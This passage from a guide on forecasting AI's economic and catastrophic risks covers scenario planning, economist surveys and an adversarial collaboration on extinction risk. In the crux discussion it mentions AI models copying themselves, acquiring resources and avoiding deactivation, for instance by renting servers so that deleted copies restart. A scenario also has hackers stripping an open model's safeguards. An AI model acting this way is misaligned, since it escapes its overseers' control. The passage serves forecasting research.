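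Suppose the labour ministry does this with its $90 million system, which pays laid-off workers and retrains them. Both the payments and the retraining are useful in Transformation Economy. In Take-Off, AI can do nearly any office job that people might retrain for, and only half of those who lose their jobs find new ones, so the payments are very valuable and the retraining is nearly useless. In Slow Burn, hardly anyone needs either.

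This suggests a new option. The ministry could build the payments part now for $50 million and add retraining later, for another $50 million, only if it turns out to be worth having. Building both parts this way costs $10 million more in total. The table gives invented savings for each part and the net result of each option, in millions of dollars:

| Scenario | Saved by payments | Saved by retraining | Build everything now | Payments first |
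|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 0 | 0 | −90 | −50 |
| Open Frontier | 60 | 60 | 30 | 20 |
| Augmented Growth | 20 | 70 | 0 | −10 |
| Transformation Economy | 180 | 120 | 210 | 200 |
| Take-Off | 250 | 0 | 160 | 200 |

Building payments first is $10 million worse than building everything in the three middle scenarios, and $40 million better in Slow Burn and Take-Off. If q is the combined probability of those two, and the five scenarios are the only possibilities, payments first is the better choice whenever

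40 × q > 10 × (1 − q), which means q > 20 per cent.

Someone who is fairly sure that AI progress will stall and someone fairly sure that it will take off should both prefer payments first to building everything. They can therefore agree on how to design the system, but they will still disagree about whether to build it, because building nothing is better in Slow Burn. To settle that, the ministry needs either probabilities or a rule for choosing without them, such as those used in robust decision making, which a later section covers.

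The new option also depends on the ministry recognising in time which future it is in. GO-Science tells officials to ask what they would have to measure to know this, and the answers are a good source of indicator questions.

### Shell and the 1973 oil crisis

Scenario planning became famous through the oil company Shell, where the economist Pierre Wack ran the scenario team from 1971 to 1981. In his *Harvard Business Review* article *Scenarios*, Wack (1985) is frank about how often the early attempts failed.

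One of the first scenario sets came from Shell's French company. It combined two uncertainties, the supply of natural gas and whether France would open up its oil market, to get four scenarios. They led only to simplistic strategies that conflicted with one another. A later set for the whole group covered a wide range of internally consistent futures, but top managers still couldn't see what to do with it.

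Wack's explanation is a problem for the standard procedure, because he thought managers learn little from combining obvious uncertainties and planners should first work out what is already bound to happen. For example, after heavy monsoon rain on the upper Ganges, anyone can predict flooding in the cities downstream a few days later. GO-Science's 2023 team made a similar distinction by listing trends it expected in almost any future, such as more capable models and a few companies staying at or near the frontier. But none of these trends determines what will happen to jobs.

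Wack's team looked for existing conditions that would shape future oil supply by studying the oil-producing countries one at a time. They concluded that no country had both ample reserves and a productive use for much more income. Saudi Arabia could pump far more oil, but the extra money would only pile up and lose value to inflation and devaluation. Iran's reserves would soon start to shrink, giving it a reason to raise prices instead of output. Oil companies were counting on production increases that weren't in these countries' interest.

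In September 1972 the team presented six scenarios. Three described different responses to an oil shortage around 1975. The other three assumed enough oil, mainly to show managers how much they would have to believe for business to continue as usual. One of these required three "miracles", the first of them geological. Shell's exploration staff gave each oil region a 30 per cent chance of yielding the reserves required. With only four regions and independent chances, the probability that all four would succeed would be 0.3⁴, or about 0.8 per cent. Later scenario planners mostly rejected probabilities, but Wack used one here to discredit a scenario.

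Managers liked the presentations, but no more than a third of Shell's important decision centres acted on them. Wack also came to think that six scenarios were far too many. His second *Scenarios* article (1985) begins with a futurist's set of six, which he found "impenetrable".

For 1973, Shell's team treated an oil shortage as certain and left open only its timing, its size and how governments would respond. They dropped the scenarios with plentiful oil and added two "phantom" scenarios in which the shortage came five or fifteen years late. A new oil facility typically took five years to bring into service and fifteen to pay off. The phantom scenarios let Shell estimate how much it would regret preparing too early, which is the cost of acting needlessly in a break-even calculation.

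The Arab oil embargo began that October. Shell (2013) claims that its decision makers were mentally prepared for the crisis because they had already imagined it. Wack's article supports the claim that the planners saw a crisis coming, although they had expected it in 1975. There is much less evidence that the scenarios made Shell more successful. Wack was describing his own programme, and he had no similar company without scenarios to compare Shell with. He also writes that the embargo convinced any managers who still had doubts, so it is hard to say what they would have done based on the scenarios alone. And Shell was already less centralised than its rivals, which could have helped it adapt even without the scenarios.

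In a popular account, Shell rose from seventh to second place among the big oil companies. Futures Garden's *Scenario Planning*, a page of personal notes, repeats this but adds that scholars dispute whether scenarios caused the rise. strategy+business, a management magazine, reports that most companies that write scenarios, including Shell, struggle to base decisions on them.

The Shell story is at least partly a success for forecasting, although planners often tell it as a victory of scenarios over forecasts. Shell's 1973 scenarios had more influence than its earlier ones, and they rested on a confident prediction that oil prices would rise steeply within a few years. Shell had dropped the scenarios with plentiful oil, so if the prediction had been wrong, the company would have prepared for a shortage that never came.

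### Testing a plan by writing its story

In *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy*, the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, asks supporters of an AI policy to write a plausible story in which the policy makes the world better, and to keep asking what happens next. If they can't write such a story, the policy has a serious problem. Writing one meets only a minimum standard, and the policy may still be a bad idea.

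Retraining is one of the group's examples. It seems sensible because people who lost their jobs in earlier waves of automation found new kinds of work. But if AI automates all knowledge work in the story, the writer has to say which jobs the retrained workers move into, whether there are enough of them, and how long it takes AI researchers to automate those as well. The ministry's system showed the same weakness in Take-Off.

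Writing a story can also expose steps that come in the wrong order. For its next scenario, the group wanted the United States and China to agree to pause AI development. It then realised that each country would need to verify the other's compliance, and that much of the technology for this didn't exist. So it added a crash programme earlier in the story to develop that technology, and changed its own policy priorities to match.

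One objection is that whoever writes the scenario also decides which policies fail in it. The AI Futures Project argues that making AI companies legally liable for harm would achieve little in a future like *AI 2027*, because the leading company must choose between losing control of its AI and losing its lead to China, and the threat of a lawsuit hardly affects that choice. Someone worried mainly about criminals misusing AI would write a different scenario, in which liability helps.

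The group accepts this objection and agrees that a modest policy needn't solve the whole problem. It suggests finding a story in which the policy makes a difference, then asking how likely that story is and how far its author had to depart from the expected course of events. This answer is reasonable, but it means the test can't replace a forecast.

The group has since applied the method to an entire strategy. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in 2026, recommends Plan A, in which the US and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* explains that the US makes only good choices in the story, while everyone else behaves naturally and tries to thwart the US when they have reason to. The outcome is meant as a minimum standard against which voters can judge any politician's AI policy.

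GO-Science leaves out new action by one government to show what that government would have to deal with. The AI Futures Project does the opposite, assuming that one government makes excellent decisions, to see whether its proposal, Plan A, could work. Rodriguez and Cox report that the project gives Plan A, or something like it, a 5 to 20 per cent chance of happening. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the plan, puts the risk of total catastrophe at roughly 15 per cent even if governments adopt it. Together, these figures give a 4 to 17 per cent chance that governments adopt such a plan and avoid catastrophe. An official considering one part of the plan should also find out how that part would work if governments don't carry out the rest, which on these estimates is 80 to 95 per cent likely.

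The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, has combined detailed stories with the systematic method. *Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, 2025) presents five scenarios for policymakers, each with two endings. According to the Centre's account of the method, the team started with 25 factors and reduced them to nine yes-or-no questions, which have 512 possible sets of answers. One question is whether AI agents can at least triple the speed of AI research. The team discarded implausible or irrelevant combinations, grouped the rest into about ten storylines, and revised them with the help of 20 outside experts, none from the AI industry. Like GO-Science, it decided against giving likelihoods.

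The Plateau scenario in the Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI* has two endings, which help readers see which events matter most. A leading company makes one last, enormous attempt in 2027 to train a better model. In one ending, the attempt disappoints investors, and AI becomes a cheap and ordinary tool. In the other, it succeeds, a rival releases a comparable model for anyone to download, and hackers remove that model's safeguards and attack shops, logistics networks and local governments. Everything before the training run is the same in both, so a forecaster can start to judge which ending is likelier by asking whether very large training runs will keep producing better models.

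The team's reasons for leaving things out also matter to anyone using the scenarios. It excluded futures in which powerful open models lead to no large-scale misuse because misuse was more relevant to policy, not because such futures were unlikely. Readers who don't know this could conclude that open models always end in disaster. The team also left job losses, which depend largely on how autonomous AI becomes, out of the final nine questions. That omission may suit a security official, but the labour ministry would need a set built around its own decision.

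### How scenarios affect judgement

The AI Futures Project admits that writing a scenario in painstaking detail may lead its writers to overestimate how likely it is. People tend to think an event is more probable if they can easily imagine it, which psychologists call the simulation heuristic. Extra detail makes a scenario easier to imagine but less likely to come true in full.

In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), Tetlock reports a related effect in political experts. When he had them break possible outcomes into more specific scenarios and judge how likely each was, their probabilities for mutually exclusive outcomes rose to an impossible total of more than 100%. The effect was stronger in "foxes", who draw on many ideas and usually forecast better, than in "hedgehogs", who rely on one big idea. Foxes seem to find it easier to imagine how almost anything could happen.

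An inflated probability can change a decision. Suppose an official thinks there is a 20 per cent chance of rapid AI progress, then reads a vivid story about it and raises the estimate to 35 per cent. The ministry's original $90 million system has a break-even probability of 30 per cent, so the official now wants to build it, even if the story contained no new evidence.

Other experiments suggest that scenarios can improve judgement. In *Multiple Scenario Development*, Paul Schoemaker (1993) found that people gave wider ranges for uncertain quantities after working with scenarios. This was probably an improvement, since people's ranges are usually too narrow. In *Cognitive Benefits of Scenario Planning*, Philip Meissner and Torsten Wulf (2013) report that scenario planning improved the quality of people's decisions and reduced framing bias, the tendency to choose differently when the same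 options are described as losses instead of gains.

Shardul Phadnis and colleagues (2015) studied experts judging long-range investments in their own field. After using several scenarios, the experts thought better of an investment if it did well in a scenario and worse of it if it did badly, but they didn't become more or less confident overall. Whoever chooses the scenarios can therefore influence the verdict. The experts also came to prefer more flexible investments, which favors options like building payments first. GO-Science's 2026 set has no scenario in which very capable AI spreads slowly, so it will probably make preparing for job losses look more worthwhile than it should.

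The findings for and against scenarios are compatible. Someone who takes more possibilities seriously will give wider ranges, and will also tend to raise the probability of each unlikely event. That helps a manager who has never considered that oil might run short, but it makes a forecaster less accurate if they had already weighed that possibility properly. None of these experiments followed organisations for years to see whether those that used scenarios did better.

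Planners reply that scenarios need to be vivid. Managers already expect a particular future, usually one in which little changes, and Wack found that a well-argued alternative often failed to change their minds. Planners also write several contrasting scenarios so that managers don't fixate on one.

The first point is persuasive, at least for people who have hardly thought about AI. The second is only partly right. Having several stories may stop readers from fixing on one of them, but Tetlock's experts overestimated the likelihood of many outcomes at once. Some stories may also influence readers more than others. Members of the public who discussed GO-Science's 2023 scenarios with it found the risks easier to imagine than the opportunities, though this may be partly because the scenarios deliberately emphasised difficult futures.

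A ministry can get most of the benefit and avoid much of the harm by collecting probabilities before anyone reads the stories, or by asking people who won't read them. It can then use the stories to look for weak points and new options. If the same people have to read the stories and give probabilities, they can adjust their probabilities until those for mutually exclusive outcomes add up to one. GO-Science's scenarios overlap, and the real future may contain parts of several, so this adjustment works only if people are asked which scenario the future will resemble most. Karger and colleagues asked economists a question of this kind about the world of 2030.

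## Locating what the two sides disagree about

A ministry that asks its advisers for probabilities may get estimates on opposite sides of the break-even probability. It then has to work out what the advisers disagree about, because evidence on a point they already agree on won't bring their estimates closer. People who argue about the future of AI may use words differently, expect AI to improve at different speeds, expect different effects from equally capable AI, or have different dates in mind.

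### Swapping one estimate at a time

Suppose Ana and Ben both advise the labour ministry. Ana puts the chance of large job losses at 40 per cent and Ben puts it at 9 per cent. If the break-even probability is 30 per cent, they will give the minister opposite advice.

The ministry should first check that they are forecasting the same thing. If "large" means two million jobs to Ana and ten million to Ben, or if Ana is thinking of 2040 and Ben of 2030, much of the gap may disappear once they agree on resolution criteria. Suppose they settle on one threshold and one year, and still say 40 and 9. The ministry then asks for the estimates behind those numbers (all invented):

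| | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of rapid AI progress | 50% | 40% |
| Chance of large job losses with rapid progress | 70% | 15% |
| Chance of large job losses without it | 10% | 5% |
| Overall chance of large job losses | 40% | 9% |

If Ben accepts Ana's view of AI progress and keeps the rest of his own, his forecast rises from 9 to 10 per cent, and his advice to the minister stays the same. If he accepts her view of job losses instead, his forecast rises to 34 per cent, and he changes his advice. Ana and Ben should therefore discuss what employers would do with very capable AI, rather than the speed of AI research.

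In their RAND report, Sarma and colleagues organise the wider dispute around three cruxes: capability, diffusion and takeoff. Capability is about whether and when AI will match people at most kinds of work. Diffusion is about how quickly companies and public bodies put AI to use. Takeoff is about how quickly AI improves once it can do AI research itself. Capability and takeoff both concern the pace of progress, but they are worth asking about separately because two people may both expect AGI in 2032 and still disagree about whether far more capable systems will follow within months or decades. Diffusion largely determines AI's effects. A labour ministry will usually care most about diffusion, while a security agency may care more about takeoff.

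### *AI 2027* and *AI as Normal Technology*

Kokotajlo and colleagues disagree with Narayanan and Kapoor on all three cruxes. In *AI 2027*, AI systems take over research at a leading American company, each generation speeds up work on the next, and superintelligence arrives around the end of 2027. Adoption is also fast, because governments clear the way for AI to build robots and factories. In *AI as Normal Technology*, companies need years to turn a new AI method into a dependable product, and their customers need longer still to reorganise their work around it, especially where mistakes are dangerous. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that a burst of AI-driven research could avoid these delays.

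Part of the apparent disagreement comes from the word "normal". Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet, so a technology can be normal in their sense and still be important.

In 2025, authors from both sides published a joint statement of common ground in the magazine *Asterisk*. It uses the term "strong AGI" for, roughly, an AI that could replace people at almost any cognitive work. Both sides expect AI to be a normal technology until it reaches that level, but think strong AGI would not be normal if built and deployed in the near future. They also agree that strong AGI may not arrive this decade, that AI will matter at least as much as the internet did, and that nobody has solved alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend. Both want AI companies to be more transparent and governments to be able to notice if a company secretly hands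 its research over to AI.

The two sides give similar answers to both conditional questions, about a world with strong AGI and a world without it, so their remaining disagreement is mostly about whether and when strong AGI will arrive. But this depends heavily on how strong AGI is defined. An AI that can do almost anything a person can do could presumably also persuade customers, retrain staff and fill in regulators' forms, so assuming that it exists means assuming that many of the obstacles to adoption are weaker. With a less demanding definition, such as "AI that passes every professional exam", the two sides would probably disagree much more about the effects.

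The statement also implies what should change each side's mind. If a company deploys strong AGI in the next few years, Narayanan and Kapoor's description of AI will have failed by a standard they accept. Equally strong evidence against *AI 2027* is harder to find, because that side allows that strong AGI may take longer than a decade. A few more years of ordinary economic growth wouldn't settle much, since both sides expect AI to look normal until shortly before it stops being normal. Record scores on existing benchmarks wouldn't either, because both sides expected AI to master most of those soon. An indicator question has to measure something closer to the disputed event, such as how much of an AI company's research its own systems can do unaided.

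In the AI Futures Project's more recent *AI 2040*, superintelligence would arrive in 2030 if governments did nothing to delay it, about two years later than in its *AI 2027*. Neither date is necessarily its authors' best guess, so the difference is only a rough measure of how far their views have moved.

### Asking about pace and effects separately

The economist Tom Cunningham argued in 2025 that most disputes about AI and growth are like this one. Karger and colleagues quote his conclusion that "the disagreement is about the AI, not about the economics." Published models give this some support. Daron Acemoglu estimates that AI will add only about 0.07 percentage points a year to productivity growth in the near term, while Anton Korinek has modelled a world after AGI in which productivity could grow by more than 18 per cent a year. Much of the difference comes from how capable each assumes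 AI will be.

To test this, Karger and colleagues asked respondents how likely each level of AI progress was and then what would happen to the economy at that level. Their final sample had 69 economists, 52 AI experts (27 from industry and 25 from policy organisations), 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the American public. The survey took eight hours on average, and experts received $100 an hour. Even so, very few of the 4,866 invited experts took part. The economists who did were younger and more often European than those invited, so the results for economists give more weight to the under-represented groups.

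The three scenarios describe what AI can do by the end of 2030:

| Scenario | Software work | Other abilities |
|---|---|---|
| Slow | Half of the freelance jobs that take an experienced person a day | Writes literature reviews like a capable PhD student; unloads dishwashers in some homes |
| Moderate | Almost all freelance jobs that take five days | Makes rapid advances in solar-cell technology in automated laboratories; drives a taxi anywhere a person can |
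| Rapid | Better than any freelance software engineer | Writes prize-quality books; compresses years of research into months or days; helps in any home or factory |

AI counts as having an ability only if it is as cheap and reliable as a person. The scenarios leave out adoption, and the instructions reminded people that regulation, social norms or practical difficulties might delay it. A scenario in which every company already used AI would have assumed an answer to half the dispute.

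For the five years to 2030, the median economist expected annual growth of 2.0 per cent in the slow scenario, 2.6 per cent in the moderate one and 3.3 per cent in the rapid one. The labour force participation rate, the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one, was 62.6 per cent at the start of 2025. Economists expected it to be 61.5 per cent in 2030 in the slow scenario and 59.3 per cent in the rapid one. For 2050, they expected 59.2 per cent and 55.0 per cent, a gap equal to about 11 million of today's adults. Karger and colleagues round this down to 10 million, and caution that rapid-progress worlds may differ from slow ones in other ways too.

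The groups gave fairly similar median forecasts for 2050:

| Group | Annual growth, overall forecast | Annual growth if AI progress is rapid | Participation rate, overall forecast | Participation rate if AI progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.5% | 58.3% | 55.0% |
| AI experts | 3.0% | 5.3% | 60.0% | 54.0% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 4.0% | 58.2% | 54.6% |
| Public | 2.8% | 4.5% | 60.0% | 57.7% |

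No group's median forecast came close to the growth of around 30 per cent a year that some writers on AI consider possible. The economists' most common explanation was slow adoption, as with electricity, cars and personal computers. They also mentioned an ageing population, trade wars, and shortages of energy and chips. Economists did expect wealth to become much more concentrated if progress is rapid, with the richest tenth of households owning 80 per cent of the country's wealth in 2050, up from about 71 per cent in 2023.

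### How much of the disagreement is about pace

Forecasters can disagree widely even when their groups' medians are similar. A quarter of the economists gave the rapid scenario a probability of 6.7 per cent or less, and another quarter gave it 20 per cent or more. To find out whether this spread explains why their growth forecasts differ, Karger and colleagues split up the variance of those forecasts, which is their average squared distance from the mean.

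They began with each person's uncertainty. As well as a median, respondents gave a low figure that they thought growth had only a 10 per cent chance of falling below, and a high figure that it had only a 10 per cent chance of exceeding. They did this once for the rapid scenario and once for the future as a whole. The researchers fitted a bell curve to each set of answers, and worked out what the answers implied about the slow and moderate scenarios combined. (They dropped people whose answers couldn't all be true together, including 7 per cent of the economists for growth to 2030.)

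If we repeatedly draw a scenario at random according to the group's probabilities, then a forecaster, then a growth rate from that forecaster's curve for that scenario, the growth rates will vary for four reasons. Each forecaster is unsure which scenario will happen and what growth would be in it, and forecasters disagree with one another about both.

In an example from the paper's appendix, forecaster A gives rapid progress a 40 per cent chance and expects growth of 8 per cent if it happens and 2 per cent if it doesn't. Forecaster B gives it a 10 per cent chance and expects growth of 6 per cent if it happens and 2.4 per cent if it doesn't. Both growth forecasts have a standard deviation of 0.9 percentage points in the rapid scenario and 0.6 otherwise.

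On average they give rapid progress a 25 per cent chance. A supplies four-fifths of that probability, so A's forecast gets a weight of 0.8 in the rapid scenario and B's gets 0.2, for an average of 7.6 per cent growth. In the other scenario, the weights are 0.4 and 0.6 and the average is 2.24 per cent. The four parts of the variance are then:

- Own uncertainty about effects: 0.25 × 0.9² + 0.75 × 0.6² = 0.47.
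- Disagreement about effects: the forecasts of 8 and 6 per cent have a weighted variance of 0.64, and the forecasts of 2 and 2.4 per cent have one of 0.04. Together, 0.25 × 0.64 + 0.75 × 0.04 = 0.19.
- Own uncertainty about pace: suppose both forecasters accept the averages of 7.6 and 2.24, which are 5.36 points apart. A's uncertainty about the scenario gives a variance of 0.4 × 0.6 × 5.36², and B's gives 0.1 × 0.9 × 5.36². The mean of the two is 4.74.
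- Disagreement about pace: with those same averages, A would expect growth of 4.38 per cent and B 2.78 per cent. Each is 0.80 from the midpoint, and 0.80² is about 0.65.

These add up to 6.05. Disagreement about pace makes up 11 per cent of the total and disagreement about effects only 3 per cent, so Cunningham would be right about A and B. The real economists gave very different results:

| Source of variance | A and B | Economists, growth to 2030 | Economists, participation in 2050 |
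|---|---|---|---|
| Own uncertainty about effects | 8% | 78.7% | 56.7% |
| Disagreement about effects | 3% | 16.1% | 39.7% |
| Own uncertainty about pace | 78% | 4.9% | 3.5% |
| Disagreement about pace | 11% | 0.3% | 0.2% |

Disagreement about how AI progress would affect economic growth to 2030 is about fifty times as large as disagreement about how fast AI will progress. If one economist gives rapid progress a 7 per cent chance, another gives it 20 per cent, and both think it would add about one percentage point to growth, their growth forecasts differ by only 0.13 points. But when economists assumed rapid progress, the middle half of their forecasts ran from 2.9 to 4.5 per cent, a range of 1.6 points. The AI experts and superforecasters showed the same pattern.

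The calculation combines the slow and moderate scenarios, so it counts disagreement about which of those is coming as disagreement about effects. The resulting error seems too small to support Cunningham's view. Economists' median forecasts for the two scenarios were only 0.6 points apart. Even if half of the economists had been certain of slow progress and half certain of moderate progress, that split would account for only about 4 per cent of the total variance, and most of the 16.1 per cent would still come from disagreement about effects.

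A more serious difficulty is that people may have imagined different things when they read about rapid progress. Someone who pictured AI that only just met the description and someone who pictured superintelligence would give different growth forecasts, and the method would count this as a disagreement about economics. Karger and colleagues accept this but think the effect was small, because people's written explanations suggest that they read the scenarios in broadly similar ways. They also acknowledge that the survey may have missed people with the most extreme views, and that its prominent charts of past data may have pulled forecasts towards historical averages.

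Cunningham may therefore be right about the public argument, in which some people expect superintelligence within a few years, but wrong about economists. A separate panel of experts surveyed in February 2026 lends some support to the result for economists. They thought rapid progress more likely than this survey's respondents did, but their economic forecasts were much the same. A better forecast of AI capability would therefore do little to reduce disagreement among economists advising a labour ministry. Studies of what happened to staff at companies that adopted AI early would probably help more.

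Even if the economists resolved all their differences about effects, the ministry would still face a lot of uncertainty. The standard deviation of growth to 2030 would fall only from about 1.5 points to 1.4, because most of the variance comes from each economist's own doubts. Agreement would help more for participation in 2050, cutting the standard deviation by about a fifth.

### Two months of argument about catastrophe

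Economists who disagree about growth at least use similar methods, which makes their dispute easier to analyze than the one over whether AI will cause an existential catastrophe. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes an adversarial collaboration on that question, in which people who disagree work together to find evidence that would change their minds. The Forecasting Research Institute ran it in April and May 2023, after experts and superforecasters in its 2022 tournament had failed to persuade one another.

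The institute recruited 11 sceptics, all of whom had put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 below 1 per cent. Nine of them were superforecasters. It also recruited 11 concerned participants, whom it expected to put the risk above 10 per cent. Most of these were AI safety researchers or generalists who knew the subject well, and staff at the project's funder, Open Philanthropy, recommended many of them. The ultimate question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning either human extinction or a collapse so severe that the population stayed below one million, or the world economy below $1 trillion a year, for a million years.

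The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. Participants argued on an online forum and had a video call with someone from the other side every two weeks. By the end, the sceptics' median forecast had risen from 0.10 to 0.12 per cent, and the concerned group's had fallen from 25 to 20 per cent. Some of that small movement had nothing to do with the discussions. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their forecasts said they did so because governments and the public had started to take AI risk seriously after the release of GPT-4.

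Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the disagreement. In a final survey, each group summarised the other's best arguments much as the other group did. The sceptics understood the argument that almost any goal gives an AI a reason to acquire resources and avoid being switched off, and the concerned group understood the argument that killing every human would be very difficult, but neither group was convinced by the other's argument.

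The participants and organisers proposed about 250 possible cruxes. Participants spent about ten minutes on each of the 33 most promising, and about an hour on each of four. For each, they estimated how likely it was to happen and how likely a catastrophe would be if it did. The best question for bringing the sides together was whether, by the end of 2030, METR or a similar group would conclude that leading AI models can make plans to copy themselves, acquire resources, and avoid deactivation outside a controlled test.

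Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate its value with the pair of opponents for whom it had the median effect, known by the aliases Blake and Yael:

| | Blake (sceptic) | Yael (concerned) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk of catastrophe at present | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 points |
| Risk if METR finds these abilities | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 points |
| Risk if it doesn't | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 points |

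If METR finds the abilities, the gap between them grows. The expected gap shrinks only because both think METR probably won't find them, in which case Yael becomes less worried. Blake gives the finding a 15 per cent chance and Yael gives it 31.5 per cent. At 22 per cent, a figure between the two, the expected gap is about 21.7 points, one point less than now. The reduction is 5.35 per cent of the disagreement on the study's own logarithmic measure, so the best crux that 22 people could find in two months would leave about 95 per cent of a typical pair's disagreement in place.

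Other questions mattered a lot to one side and hardly at all to the other. By a measure explained in the next section, the concerned group's most informative question for 2030 was whether leading alignment researchers would halve their estimates of the risk. If that happened, the median sceptic wouldn't change their forecast. The sceptics' most informative question was whether superforecasters would become much more worried. Each side mostly trusted people who already reasoned as it did, which suggests that the disagreement is partly about what counts as good evidence. The sceptics wanted real demonstrations of danger and expected the world to change slowly, as it usually has. The concerned group gave more weight to theoretical arguments and pointed out that many large animals died out after humans arrived.

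Economic growth was a poor crux, even though people often argue about it. The concerned group gave a 43 per cent chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15 per cent in some year before 2070, and the sceptics gave it 2 per cent. But participants disagreed about how such growth would affect the risk of catastrophe. Ten thought it would make catastrophe more likely, eight thought less likely, and four thought it would make no difference, with both groups split. Some took rapid growth as a sign that AI was becoming dangerously powerful, and others took it as a sign that humans could control powerful AI well enough to make money from it.

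Progress in mathematics was another weak crux. One question asked whether, by 2030, AI would be responsible for solving the Collatz conjecture, one of Hilbert's unsolved problems or one of the Millennium Prize problems. The median sceptic thought this more likely than the median concerned participant did, at 20 per cent against 10 per cent. The concerned group's median forecast of catastrophe was 20 per cent if AI solved such a problem and about 24 per cent if it didn't. The sceptics' median forecasts were 0.12 per cent and 0.10 per cent. If participants correctly predicted how their views would change, AI solving one of these problems should hardly alter either side's forecast of catastrophe.

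The METR question runs until the end of 2030 unless a qualifying finding comes sooner, and it may be hard to judge. A model that rents servers from several companies, so that a new copy starts whenever someone deletes an old one, has in a sense avoided deactivation. Breaking into a secure data centre and hiding there would be far harder. Participants may have given different forecasts only because they had different feats in mind.

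### Changing the outcome and the horizon

The two groups agreed about more than their headline forecasts suggest. Both thought it about 90 per cent likely that AI would outperform people at more than 95 per cent of economically relevant cognitive work by 2100. They disagreed about what would happen next. The median concerned participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, while the median sceptic expected this in 2450. Sceptics thought that some important tasks would still need people and that robots would improve more slowly than software. They also gave a 20 per cent chance that society would develop powerful AI by 2100 but not use it widely, compared with 4 per cent for the concerned group.

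Rosenberg and colleagues then asked about a wider set of bad outcomes from AI: extinction, the loss of half the population, or a collapse in human wellbeing. They also extended the period to a thousand years. The median forecasts were:

| Period in which one of these first happens | Concerned | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
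| Never in the next thousand years | 60% | 70% |

Over the whole period, the concerned group gave a 40 per cent chance of a bad outcome and the sceptics gave 30 per cent. These estimates are close, given that the two groups started out differing by a factor of more than a hundred.

Widening the definition while keeping the 2100 deadline cut the ratio between the concerned and sceptical forecasts from about 170 to less than five. But the gap in percentage points grew from about 20 to 27, because the concerned group also thought the milder disasters fairly likely. Extending the horizon reduced the gap to 10 points, because sceptics expect many of the same dangers, only later.

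This agreement is useful for some decisions. A foundation setting up an institute to study AI risk for the next century could get support from both groups. The agreement helps much less with a choice that depends on the next ten years, because the two sides still disagree about that period. Nobody has shown that people can forecast anything a thousand years ahead, and many participants said their own long-range numbers were very uncertain.

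### Double crux

Two people can look for a crux in conversation, without a survey or a research team. The Center for Applied Rationality, a non-profit that runs workshops on reasoning, teaches a method called double crux. Each person lists beliefs that would change their mind about the main question if they turned out to be false. The two compare lists until they find a claim they disagree about that would change either person's mind if that person were wrong about it. Then they drop the original argument and investigate that claim. If it is too vague to check, they repeat the process on it.

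Ana and Ben could do this in an hour. Ana might say she would stop expecting large job losses if companies that adopted AI early were still hiring as many junior staff as before. Ben might say he would start expecting large losses if those companies had stopped hiring junior staff. They would then have a double crux, and the ministry could look up the hiring figures. Because each begins with what would change their own mind, neither wastes time attacking arguments the other doesn't rely on.

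The evidence that double crux works is mostly anecdotal, and there seem to be no controlled trials. The closest thing to a test is probably the adversarial collaboration, whose organisers moderated about 35 hour-long calls. In these calls, a sceptic and a concerned participant summarised each other's views and then looked for cruxes. The calls helped to produce good summaries and a long list of questions, but very little agreement. The study had no comparison group arguing in the ordinary way, so we can't tell whether the format helped. The participants were also chosen because they disagreed strongly, and most pairs of advisers will be easier to reconcile.

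A common objection is that people rarely hold a view for one reason. Someone with ten modest reasons to worry about AI could give up any one of them and stay worried. The results of the collaboration fit this objection, since the most informative questions were different for the two sides and no single question narrowed the disagreement much. Ana and Ben can allow for this by asking how far a claim would move each of them, without requiring it to change anyone's mind completely. An answer to the hiring question that moved Ben from 9 to 25 per cent wouldn't change his advice by itself, but it would bring him close to the ministry's threshold of 30.

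People can also be wrong about their own cruxes. Rosenberg and colleagues noticed that concerned participants often didn't expect new AI policies to change their forecasts much. But when governments began to pay attention to AI risk that spring, several of these participants lowered their forecasts substantially. Before anyone looks up the hiring figures, Ana and Ben should write down how far they expect their forecasts to move, then compare that with the actual change.

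## Finding near-term questions that would change minds

Two people who disagree about 2050 or 2100 can't yet check who is right, so they need an indicator question, which can be answered sooner and bears on the ultimate one. Forecasting sites host hundreds of questions about AI, but the popular ones, such as those on AI playing chess or making films, are mostly interesting for their own sake. Their answers may provide little evidence about what AI will do to jobs or to human survival.

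The Forecasting Research Institute tried to get better questions by interviewing experts. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) describe the method and test it on the risk of human extinction from AI.

### The conditional-tree interview

A conditional tree is a diagram that starts from a forecast of the ultimate question and branches at each event that would change it. The interview takes about an hour:

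1. The interviewer states the ultimate question and asks for a probability. In the study, the question was whether AI would cause the human population to fall below 5,000 before 2100. A rough number is fine, but "it's likely if we do nothing" isn't, because the rest of the interview needs an all-things-considered starting point.
2. The interviewee names the main forces that could raise or lower that probability over the next few decades.
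3. They agree on a first date, such as 2030. The interviewee lists events that could happen by then, have at least a 10 per cent chance, and would raise the forecast a lot. The interviewer reads the list back, and the interviewee picks the best event or joins several with "and" or "or".
4. The interviewee says how likely the event is, and what the ultimate forecast would be if it happened.
5. They suppose that the event has happened, move to a later date such as 2050, and repeat steps 3 and 4. If there is time, they do the same for a third date.

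The result is one path of increasingly strong warning signs. When interviewees already thought extinction was very likely, the interviewers usually asked for reassuring events instead.

The 10 per cent rule exists because an event that almost certainly won't happen makes a poor indicator. Even with the rule, interviewees tended to propose dramatic, improbable events rather than duller, more likely ones.

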